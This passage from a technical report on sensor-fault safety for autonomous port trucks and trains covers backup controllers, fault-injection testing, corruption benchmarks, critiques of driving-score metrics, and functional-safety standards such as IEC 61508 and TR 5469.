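A frozen camera image could cause the same accident by continuing to show "proceed", so the shield handles a blank camera better than one that repeats an old picture. Requiring recent confirmation of each "proceed" signal and checking that the image is new would fix this weakness. None of the runs included a sensor fault, and the researchers selected images to match the train's position instead of simulating a continuous ride, so the rates are weak evidence about real trains. The interaction between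 the two protections could still occur in any system that combines them.

### What each guarantee depends on

The table lists the main assumptions behind each method and those that fail when bad weather or a power loss affects several sensors together. It omits the Dependability Cage because that method has been tested but has no proof.

| Method | Faults it covers | What must be true | What shared bad weather breaks | What shared power loss breaks |
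|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | Any fault in the learned controller | Correct state, accurate braking model, working backup | Correct state and braking model | Correct state, perhaps the backup itself |
| Barrier function with a margin | Errors of any sensor within a known limit | Exact model of motion | The error limit | The error limit, once readings stop |
| Fault-tolerant neural barrier function | One pattern from a list | Enough healthy sensors with bounded errors, valid trained function | The list and the error limits | The list, if no pattern includes every sensor on the failed line |
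| Barrier condition for every plausible state | Any errors in up to s sensors | Exact linear model, no noise in healthy sensors | The maximum s | The maximum s |
| Synergistic Simplex | Missed stationary obstacles | Working LiDAR, correct lane detection | LiDAR range and lane detection | The LiDAR, and so the backup |
| KI-LOK shield | No signal found at a known position | Correct map and train position, correct reading of signals found | Correct reading of signals | Train position, if its sensors share the supply |

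Rain can break two assumptions at once because it weakens the sensors and makes the road slippery. If the achievable deceleration falls from 4 to 2 m/s², the truck needs 25 metres to stop from 36 km/h instead of 12.5. A decision module with a perfect distance reading would still switch too late if it used the dry-road figure.

Power loss is easier to prepare for. The backup can have its own supply, and the vehicle can have brakes that engage when power or pressure is lost, as trains do. Designers can also base the fault patterns on shared causes such as fuses, brackets and clocks. If the port truck's seven LiDARs were on two power lines, one pattern per LiDAR and one per line would make nine patterns, which would need 45 Kalman filters. The truck would also have to locate itself without any LiDAR, because the method compares estimates with both lines removed.

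Such a list helps little in weather that degrades every sensor to some extent. It is safer to slow down or stop while the error limits still hold and the backup controller still has enough information to choose a suitable place to stop.

### Does a cautious backup stop too often?

Every safety margin makes the backup intervene earlier, and a backup that repeatedly stops a fleet harms the service it is meant to protect. Operators may also switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third.

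The results above support the objection. Perception Simplex finished only one route in ten when the obstacle was harmless, and the KI-LOK train stopped for signals that did not exist. Even if each of 100 trucks makes just one needless two-minute stop in an eight-hour shift, the fleet loses about 0.4% of its working time, or 2.5% if every stopped truck also holds up five others.

But most of these stops come from poor information or crude responses, and designers can improve both. The developers of Auto GCAS measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late. A barrier function can ask for gentle braking where a Simplex switch would brake fully. Lane data let Synergistic Simplex finish seven routes in ten without a collision.

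A backup controller can safely use extra information to be less cautious only while that information is correct. A truck could use the learned lane data while its sensors are working, and return to braking for every nearby obstacle when a separate health signal indicates a camera or LiDAR fault. It would stop more often during faults but avoid those extra stops on normal shifts.

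## Testing controllers by injecting sensor faults

If a backup controller is meant to brake for every nearby obstacle during a LiDAR fault and drive normally the rest of the time, tests need to show that it does both. Real faults are too rare and irregular to wait for, so engineers cause them on purpose and record how the controller responds. This is called fault injection. Engineers start with the accidents the machine could cause and choose specific faults that could lead to them. They inject these faults into recorded data, then into a simulation, then into a rig with the real on-board computer, and finally into a vehicle on a closed site.

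### From a hazard to a test case

The hazard analysis lists possible accidents, such as a port truck hitting a person beside a container stack. Engineers work backwards from each accident to identify what information would have to be missing or wrong, which sensors supply it, and what form the bad data could take. For example, the front camera could freeze on a picture of an empty lane, or mud could cover the part of a LiDAR that faces the stack.

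*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) provides a checklist for this step. It sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, while fog and glare fall under ISO 21448, which covers the limits of equipment that works as designed. A team that analyses faults under only one of these standards will therefore leave a whole group of them out of its tests.

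Possenti and colleagues' free toolkit has 94 routines for damaging sensor data (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar), each with four severity levels. It can apply faults in bursts, and it labels every frame with the fault's category and severity, so engineers can compare a detector's alarms with the faults that were injected. It does not cover satellite positioning, so a port would have to add that. Possenti and colleagues show what the damaged data looks like but do not measure how any controller responds to it.

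Each test case also needs an onset, a duration, a severity and a recovery. Choosing the onset at random wastes most runs. If the truck is vulnerable only during the two seconds when a person steps out, a fault that starts at a random moment in a ten-minute run falls within that window in about one run in 300. Engineers can instead tie the onset to the event and vary it by a few tenths of a second either way.

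Fault durations should include values just below and just above the fault detector's limits. A detector that needs three suspicious readings in a row to raise an alarm will miss a fault that repeatedly corrupts two readings and leaves the next one intact. The tests should also include outages of several minutes, like the port truck's.

How damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how much the fault will harm the controller. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that motion blur hardly changes the distribution of pixel values in an image but still sharply lowers detection scores. Raising the severity of a fault until the controller fails is safer than stopping when the image looks bad.

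After a fault, the data might return correctly, return with a jump as satellite positions did after the Belgian bridges, or fail again a few seconds later.

### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Missed objects, slow alarms, false alarms | Whether the vehicle would have crashed |
| Simulation | Collisions, wrong stops, the effect of onset time | How real sensors fail, delays in the on-board computer |
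| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Late data, overloaded processors | How real sensors fail, faults in wiring and brakes |
| Vehicle on a closed site | Behaviour of the complete machine | Rare combinations, and cases too dangerous to stage |

Software can apply hundreds of faults to the same hour of recorded driving, and the data it leaves unaltered keeps the noise and clutter of a real place. In CARLA and other simulators, the controller's actions affect what its sensors detect next, so a fault can lead to a collision. CARLA models road vehicles, so it can be adapted to port trucks. Tests of vessels need simulators that reproduce currents, and tests of trains need ones that reproduce long braking distances.

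In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, the driving software runs on the real on-board computer while a simulator supplies its sensor data and carries out its commands. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used such a rig to delay camera frames until the driving software discarded them. The table shows how often a modular driving system completed each manoeuvre.

| Share of frames lost | Sharp bend | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
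|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

Losing one frame in ten hardly affects following but causes almost half of the overtaking attempts to fail. Testers who checked only following would have approved this system.

Rigs run in real time, which makes them slow. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes per run, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. They trained a language model to write the test scenarios and estimate that it cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. For a campaign of 1,000 runs covering 20 fault types, the total time falls only from 440 to 203 hours, because the runs take as long as before. With 10% of frames lost, overtaking succeeded in 62% of the generated tests and 55% of the hand-written ones, though it was the weakest manoeuvre in both. Generated tests therefore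 seem better suited to finding weak points than to measuring failure rates.

On a closed site, engineers can unplug a LiDAR, smear mud on a lens or bend a bracket. They use dummies in place of people and usually need official permission to jam satellite signals. They can complete perhaps a few dozen runs a day, too few to explore many combinations, so site tests are best used to check the simulator. Engineers repeat a sample of the simulated cases on the site and compare detection times and stopping distances with the simulated ones. If these disagree, the simulated results for every other case are in doubt too.

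### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks are a standard form of the recorded-data stage. They damage a public dataset in fixed ways so researchers can compare perception networks on the same faults. One such benchmark is RoboBEV, by Xie and colleagues. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on LiDAR, and *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the combination of cameras and LiDAR. All three use three severity levels.

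| Benchmark | Damaged sensors | Types of damage | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBEV | Cameras | 8, plus loss of a whole sensor type | Darkness, snow, lost frames |
| Robo3D | LiDAR | 8 | Wet ground, interference from other LiDARs, missing beams |
| MultiCorrupt | Cameras and LiDAR | 10 | Fog, misalignment of up to 3 degrees, frozen frames |

All three report an average retention, which MultiCorrupt calls "resistance ability" and the other two call "resilience rate". For damage type c with severities s = 1, 2 and 3, it is

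R_c = (P_c,1 + P_c,2 + P_c,3) / (3 × P_clean)

where P is the network's score. The overall figure is the mean over all types of damage. RoboBEV and Robo3D add a corruption error, which compares a network's shortfall from a perfect score with that of a reference network:

CE_c = Σ(1 − P_c,s) / Σ(1 − P_ref,c,s)

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In RoboBEV, the camera-only detectors DETR3D and Sparse4D have nuScenes detection scores of 42% and 54% on clean data, and both average about 30% on damaged data. Their corruption errors are almost identical, but DETR3D has a retention of 0.71 and Sparse4D only 0.55, because Sparse4D's score on clean data is higher. Choosing by retention alone would therefore favor DETR3D, even though it performs worse on clean data and no better on damaged data.

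The average also depends on which types of damage are included. BEVFusion retains an average of 0.83 over the ten types in MultiCorrupt. Essl and colleagues used only five of these, and their BEVFusion retained 0.75. The two networks hardly differ, since the MultiCorrupt figures for the same five types also average 0.75. The choice of types can also change the ranking. CMT has the highest average of the five detectors in MultiCorrupt and TransFusion the fourth highest, but they swap places when only the three camera-only types are counted. An operator should therefore weight the results by the faults in its own hazard analysis instead of using the published average.

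Benchmarks also tend to leave out the worst faults. Xie and colleagues chose severities that do not completely destroy performance. Their "LiDAR failure" keeps a 90-degree sector of data in front of the car, because none of the fusion networks they tested could work without any LiDAR data. Even with that sector, BEVFusion's mean average precision fell from 68.5% to 7.9%. MultiCorrupt randomly drops up to 60% of camera frames but does not test a complete loss of LiDAR.

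These benchmarks score detections rather than driving, so none of them tests how a controller responds when a fault begins or when good data returns.

### From a missed object to a collision

Only a closed-loop test can show whether a missed object leads to a collision. It can also expose failures unrelated to detection. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests learned driving systems on fully blocked roads in the CARLA simulator. In one case, TransFuser++, which uses a camera and LiDAR, correctly detected a vehicle across the road but hit it after planning to continue at full speed. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best systems had almost perfect scores on the same routes without the wall and zero with it, even though TransFuser++'s LiDAR could measure the distance to the wall.

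Fail2Drive changes the scene and leaves the sensors intact, but its design suits fault injection well. It has 100 pairs of routes, and the routes in each pair have the same location and traffic but differ in one deliberate way. If that difference were a sensor fault, each pair would yield a retention figure. Under Fail2Drive's scene changes, the share of routes TransFuser++ completed successfully fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, a retention of 0.78, while its driving score had a retention of 0.91. The share of successful routes is the more useful figure here because the driving score still gives partial credit for a route that ends in a collision.

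### Scores that hide a wrong decision

Stopping is often the right decision after a sensor fault. Two critiques from October and November 2026 show that common closed-loop scores can penalise a correct stop or reward a vehicle for getting stuck.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, varied the gap between two parked cars in CARLA from 3.64 metres to zero. They classified the four narrowest gaps as blocked and ran each driving system three times on each. The table shows five of the seven systems.

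| Driving system | Stopped at a blocked gap | Mean driving score at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 runs | 52.2 |
| TF++ | 12 of 12 | 40.6 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based reference | 12 of 12 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in every run but still scored highest, because the distance it gained by driving on outweighed the penalty for contact. BridgeDrive did the same and scored lowest, so the score does not consistently reward or penalise driving on.

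Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy:

DA = ½ × (share of clean passes where the way is open + share of stops where it is blocked)

A system that always stops gets 0.5, and so does one that never stops but passes every open gap cleanly. The researchers also tested left turns across oncoming traffic, where the right decision is sometimes to wait. Over all the tests with a blocked or waiting case, BridgeDrive had a fairly high driving score of 71.8 but a decision accuracy of only 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, 59.5, with a decision accuracy of 0.49. The rule-based reference had a decision accuracy of 0.74. These figures depend on the definition of "blocked", which includes a safety margin, so one gap counted as blocked even though it was 23 centimetres wider than the car.

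The same measure would work for sensor faults if engineers varied the remaining sensing range instead of the gap. The mode table gives the correct decision, such as pulling over once the truck can no longer detect a person 38 metres ahead. Engineers can then plot how often the controller pulls over at each range. Bulat and colleagues mark the point where such a curve crosses one half. This point is useful for comparing systems but too lenient as a safety limit, because the controller still makes the wrong decision in half of the runs.

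They also found that CARLA runs are not exactly reproducible. Two runs with the same scenario, system and random seed scored 53.7 and 32.2 because the physics diverged after a collision. If the first had been the healthy run and the second the faulty one, the retention would have been 0.60 even if the fault had no effect. Each condition therefore needs several runs.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examines Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes. Bench2Drive's comfort score is the share of one-second segments in which acceleration, jerk and rotation stay within limits. A stationary car meets every limit, so each segment it spends standing still counts as comfortable. Across eight driving systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. VAD, which stood still 48% of the time, had the highest comfort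 score. Scoring comfort by distance travelled reduced the correlation to 0.06. Under the original score, a fault that left a truck stuck in a terminal lane could raise the truck's comfort score.

The critique also found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a network's steering with steering towards the next point on the route, and that in some scenarios it did so in more than half of the frames. When the researchers switched this off, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 on a ten-route subset, while VAD's hardly changed. The simulator supplies the route points, so the replacement steering would continue even if every sensor had failed.

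On the same ten routes, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a controller that ignores its sensors, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the route points. It scored 48.6, close to both networks' original scores, and would have a retention of 1.0 under any sensor fault. Every fault campaign should include such a controller as a baseline. If a learned controller with a failed LiDAR scores no higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that it uses its remaining sensors.

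### What to measure

No single score can cover all of this, so a campaign should report at least six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Score with the fault divided by score without it, on the same routes | Loss of function |
| Worst case | Lowest result for any fault, severity and scene | One dangerous fault among many harmless ones |
| Detection time | Time from the onset of the fault to the alarm, plus the share of faults missed | Slow or absent alarms |
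| Time to a safe state | Time from the onset to the correct degraded mode or stop | Alarms without a proper response |
| False stops | Unnecessary stops per hour with healthy sensors | Too much caution |
| Behaviour on recovery | Largest steering and braking response when data returns, and number of mode changes | Jerks and repeated switching |

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists the completion rate, the type of failure and the deviation from the intended path when camera and LiDAR data are disturbed.

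Retention can't be calculated from Tao and colleagues' results because they did not publish a score for the healthy case, with no sensor faults. A driving score of 40 under a fault means a retention of 0.80 if the healthy score is 50, but 0.44 if it is 90. Running the healthy case on the same routes adds little work.

Average detection times can mislead because they leave out missed faults. A detector that catches nine faults in 0.2 seconds each and misses the tenth still averages 0.2 seconds. Testers should measure the time to reach a safe state from the start of the fault, not from the alarm, because measuring from the alarm leaves out the detection delay.

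Engineers should repeat the worst fault cases with new runs before acting on them, to find out which are really worse than the rest. Suppose a controller has a 5% chance of failing in any run, whatever the fault, and engineers run each of 740 fault cases three times. About five cases will fail at least twice by chance alone.

If the target is no more than one false stop per 100 hours, the campaign needs several hundred hours of fault-free driving data to check this. Recordings from normal shifts can supply this data for the fault detector, since its false alarms do not depend much on what the truck does next.

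### Counting the combinations

The figure of 740 comes from a vehicle with eight sensors, each of which can be healthy or have one of five types of fault. Together they have

6⁸ = 1,679,616

joint states, including the one with no fault. At 12 minutes per run on a rig, trying each state once would take 38 years. But only 8 × 5 = 40 states have exactly one fault, and 28 × 25 = 700 have exactly two. Running these 740 takes about six days.

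Testing all single and double faults is a sensible minimum, but some systems fail only after losing more than two sensors. The port truck's positioning needs only two of its seven LiDARs, so these tests would not show that it fails when only one is left. Engineers can find such thresholds with few tests by switching off one sensor after another until the controller fails, then repeating this in a few different orders.

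Triple faults are also less rare than they may seem. If each of the eight sensors is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more are faulty at once for about one hour in 18,500. A fleet of 100 trucks working around the clock would average one such hour about every eight days. Shared causes make triple faults more frequent, so each shared cause needs its own test case, however many sensors it affects.

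A list of pairs also leaves out the severity and order of the faults. With three severities per fault, the 740 cases become 6,420. Order can matter because a truck that loses its LiDAR first has already slowed down when its camera fails, while one that loses its camera first may still be at full speed when its LiDAR fails.

Software testers often use a more compact form of pairwise testing, in which each run sets the state of every component and every combination of states for any two components occurs in at least one run. For eight sensors with six states each, the theoretical minimum is 36 runs. If the states are evenly mixed, though, six or seven sensors are faulty in a typical run. A controller that simply stops would pass, and engineers would learn nothing about how it handles any particular pair of faults.

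Search software can look for the most harmful combinations instead. Possenti and colleagues mention one such tool, DriveFI, which looks for the faults with the greatest effect on safety. This kind of search finds failures in far fewer runs, but it does not measure how likely each one is.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each run. The probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

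p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a controller that completes n independent runs without a failure has a failure probability below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred such runs therefore show only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. On Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, the driving system completed every sharp bend when 1% of frames were missing. Their percentages suggest 240 runs per case, so the true failure rate could still be as high as just over 1%.

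The rule works for operating hours too. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, a rate typical of the strictest targets, engineers would need

3 / 10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours

without one. A fleet of 100 trucks working around the clock would take more than 340 years. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours.

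Fault injection shortens testing because testers don't have to wait for faults to occur. Suppose a LiDAR fault occurs once per 1,000 hours, and accidents caused by it must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The truck may then fail in at most one in 100,000 such faults. Demonstrating this takes 300,000 injected faults without a failure. At 12 minutes per fault, the tests take 60,000 hours, or about four months on 20 rigs.

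This calculation is valid only if the fault rate is right and the injected faults resemble real ones. The runs must also be independent samples of the conditions the truck will meet, so 300,000 repetitions of one bend would not count. The result covers only accidents that start with this particular fault.

### Rare-event simulation and field data

Simulation can reduce the number of runs further by making dangerous conditions more common. In importance sampling, engineers choose such conditions more often than they occur in reality and give each failure a weight to correct for this:

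P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

Here p(x) is the real probability of condition x and q(x) is its probability in the test. Suppose a person steps out in fog in one of 10,000 real trips but in half of the simulated ones. Each failure in that condition then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce five such failures and no others, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million trips. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to produce one failure.

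Another method, splitting, divides the path to an accident into stages. The simulation saves the runs in which the truck comes within 10 metres of a person, restarts many copies from those moments, then saves the runs that come within 5 metres, and so on. Multiplying together the share of runs that reach each stage gives the overall probability. If there are six stages and 10% of runs reach each one, the probability is again one in a million, and 1,000 runs per stage make 6,000 in total.

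Both methods rely on the simulator being accurate in the situations where engineers have the least data to check it. Importance sampling also depends on p(x). If fog is ten times as common in the port as the engineers assumed, the estimate is too low by a factor of up to ten. Importance sampling can also miss a failure that occurs under conditions the test rarely selects, and the result would not show that a failure had been missed.

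Field data can correct some of these assumptions. Maintenance records and vehicle logs show how often each sensor fails, for how long, and which sensors fail together. For example, few engineers would have thought to test for the port truck's overlapping LiDAR failures. Engineers can replay the logs to a new controller, although the recorded data does not change in response to the controller's actions.

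Logs are also incomplete because they contain only the faults that the vehicle's software noticed. A slow drift in position may never appear as a fault. Data from a mild winter provides little evidence of how the controller handles ice. Accident-free hours are also evidence about the software version that was driving, and a retrained fusion network may respond differently to the same fault. Engineers therefore have to repeat the fault-injection tests after every update before they can rely on the old record.

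## Functional-safety standards and failure-rate targets

Engineers and certifiers use functional-safety standards to decide how reliable a protective system has to be. These standards set targets such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Most of them build on IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry, and sector standards adapt it to railways, machinery, process plants and road vehicles.

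### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazardous event threatens. On a port truck, one safety function would be stopping before the truck hits a person in its path. That function includes everything from the sensors to the brakes.

The university textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that a safety integrity level (SIL) always belongs to a particular function, so a truck as a whole does not have one. A risk analysis sets the level, which limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

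| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The PFD column is for functions needed less than once a year on average. A function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ fails on one demand in 200. The PFH column is for functions needed more often or continuously, such as obstacle detection on a moving truck.

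The SIL also determines how carefully engineers must work. For example, the standard highly recommends automated checks of error-prone program code at SIL 3 and 4 but makes no recommendation at the lower levels. The standard includes these rules because the failure probabilities do not account for every kind of design and software mistake.

### Redundant sensors and shared failures

The most troublesome hardware failures are dangerous and undetected, meaning that the sensor can no longer do its job and no alarm signals the fault. Such a failure stays hidden until the next proof test, a periodic check designed to reveal it. Suppose a sensor has λ = 10⁻⁶ of these failures per hour, and technicians test it once a year (T = 8,760 hours). Part 6 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives detailed methods for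 calculating the resulting probability of failure, but simplified formulas are enough here.

A failure occurs halfway through the year on average, so the probability that a single sensor has failed when the machine needs it is

PFD = λT/2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³

Now suppose there are two sensors and either can stop the machine. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2. The function fails only if both sensors have failed. At time t after the last test, the probability of this is about (λt)², and the average over the year is

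PFD = (λT)²/3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

This assumes that the sensors fail independently. If 5% of failures hit both at once, for example because they share a fuse, these common-cause failures add

0.05 × λT/2 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

This is more than eight times the independent part. The table includes two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), in which at least two of three sensors must signal a stop.

| Voting | PFD from independent failures | PFD with 5% shared failures | SIL range of the second figure |
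|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 1oo2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 2oo3 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |

Without shared failures, both redundant designs would reach the SIL 4 range. Adding a third sensor that can also stop the machine alone (1oo3) would reduce the contribution from independent failures to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, but the total would still be 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Separate fuses and mountings would help far more because they reduce shared failures. The advantage of 2oo3 over 1oo2 is that one sensor's false alarm cannot stop the machine.

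The same sensors give a similar result for a function in constant use. A single sensor has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is the lower limit of the SIL 1 range. For a 1oo2 pair, independent failures contribute λ²T, or 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and failures that affect both sensors at once contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸, which puts the pair in the SIL 3 range. All these figures cover only the sensors, but the failure-rate limit applies to the sensors, computer and brakes combined.

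IEC 61508 requires a minimum hardware fault tolerance as well as a good calculated figure. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults a group of devices can have and still work, and it is one for both 1oo2 and 2oo3. The required minimum depends on how well engineers know the device's failure modes and on its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that either lead to a safe state or trigger an alarm. Lundteigen expects most smart sensors to fall into the less predictable category, and a LiDAR normally would too. With a safe failure fraction of 85%, one such device can support only SIL 1, and a pair in 1oo2 only SIL 2, even though the calculation above gives SIL 3 for the pair. According to Lundteigen, these rules limit the harm from optimistic failure rates.

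### Behaviour after a detected fault

A dangerous failure detected by a diagnostic check counts towards the safe failure fraction only if the system then goes to a safe state or someone fixes the fault quickly enough. For example, if a truck detects that its LiDAR has failed but keeps driving, the failure does not count towards the fraction.

Engineers therefore have to specify the response to a fault in advance. According to Lundteigen, the safety requirements under IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, must define, among other things, the action that follows a detected fault, the response time, a realistic repair time and the conditions for resetting the system after a shutdown.

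*Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2026) gives the example of a rotating machine with three speed sensors. When one sensor persistently disagrees with the others, the software excludes it and raises an alarm. The machine may then run on the remaining two for up to 24 hours. If nobody has repaired the sensor by then, or if a second one fails, the machine shuts down.

The example also shows that software can easily diverge from its specification. Houtermans describes the degraded arrangement as 1oo2, which would tolerate one more fault. But the sample code stops the machine only when both remaining sensors report overspeed. This is two-out-of-two voting (2oo2), so a hidden fault in either sensor disables the overspeed shutdown.

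With the failure rate used above, a 2oo2 pair has a PFD of about λT, or 8.8 × 10⁻³. Running this way for 24 hours a year adds only 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to the yearly average PFD, but doing so for a month raises the average from 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻³, the edge of the SIL 2 range. A mode table for a port truck should therefore limit how long the truck may stay in each degraded mode, as well as how fast it may drive.

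### Why these sums leave out a trained network

The formulas describe random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times as parts age or break. A trained network's errors are mostly systematic. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation.

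Suppose a truck's neural network fails to recognise people who are lying down. The weakness is there from the first day, and a yearly proof test that replaces worn parts will not remove it. A second computer running the same network on the same images misses the same people, so the share of common failures is 100%, not 5%. The accident rate depends on how often people lie in the truck's path, not on the age of the hardware.

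Ordinary software has systematic faults too, and IEC 61508 addresses them with rules for specification, review and testing. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, because a trained network cannot satisfy several of these rules. The network's specification is only implicit in its training data, reviewers cannot check its logic line by line, and its behaviour in new situations is hard to predict.

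### What other standards add for degraded sensing

| Standard | Subject | A problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in road-vehicle electronics and software | A LiDAR overheats and stops |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Fog hides a person from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | A network misses a person who is visible in the image |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Nobody has justified the vehicle's response to a lost sensor |
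| EN 50126 and EN 50129 | Railway safety process and hardware | A train has to switch to a degraded mode |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems | Nobody has measured how well the system fails safely |

ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with four automotive levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), engineers assign a level to each hazard and apply it to the resulting safety goal and requirements. The level determines which design and testing methods the standard recommends.

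ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components. Its safety requirements come partly from a definition of the inputs the AI must handle and from weaknesses that appear in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). For a fusion network, those inputs should include missing and damaged sensor data.

One incident can involve all three standards. If a LiDAR breaks down in fog, the breakdown is a fault and the camera's poor view is a performance limit. If the network also depends almost entirely on LiDAR, as BEVFusion does, that dependence is a weakness of the trained model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that conventional programs that prepare the sensor data stay under ISO 26262 even when they are part of an AI system.

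*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that they have not done this for level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under limited conditions. The problem is worse when a sensor is missing, because engineers then need a separate error rate for each degraded mode. ISO is still working on the subject, and ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for two new parts, one on definitions and one on general requirements.

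UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The standard covers everything from sensing to action, including the AI. Its developers intended it for every type of autonomous product, so a port or a railway could use it, perhaps after adapting its checklists. It does not set SIL-style failure-rate targets. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) aims to supply methods for such a safety case but describes full certification as not yet possible.

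For railways, EN 50126 covers the safety process, EN 50128 covers software and EN 50129 covers hardware. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) argue that engineers can use these conventional standards to certify a train's switch to a degraded mode after a sensor failure, because the switching rules are ordinary logic that reviewers can check. This argument does not extend to the learned part of obstacle detection, because EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against errors caused by imperfect training.

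IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, concentrates on what happens after something goes wrong. It describes how to test and certify fail-safe behaviour, grades that behaviour from weak to strong, and gives advice for systems that do badly. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written during the standard's development, lists worn components, environmental stress and a system's inadequate model of its environment as causes of failure. These causes cover degraded sensing well, but a strong rating for stopping safely does not establish how often a system will have to stop.

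### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 is the most direct attempt to connect IEC 61508 with AI. It is a technical report, so it describes options and does not set requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in the system and by how well engineers can verify it. The port-truck examples below are illustrative.

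| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a port truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make automated decisions | A fusion network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, for functions with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | A program that generates fault tests |
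| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A traffic planner that keeps trucks further apart |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that reads container numbers |

An AI technology is in Class I if existing safety standards are sufficient to develop and review it. It is in Class II if they are not but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough, and in Class III if no such methods are known. Different parts of one network can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run it may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

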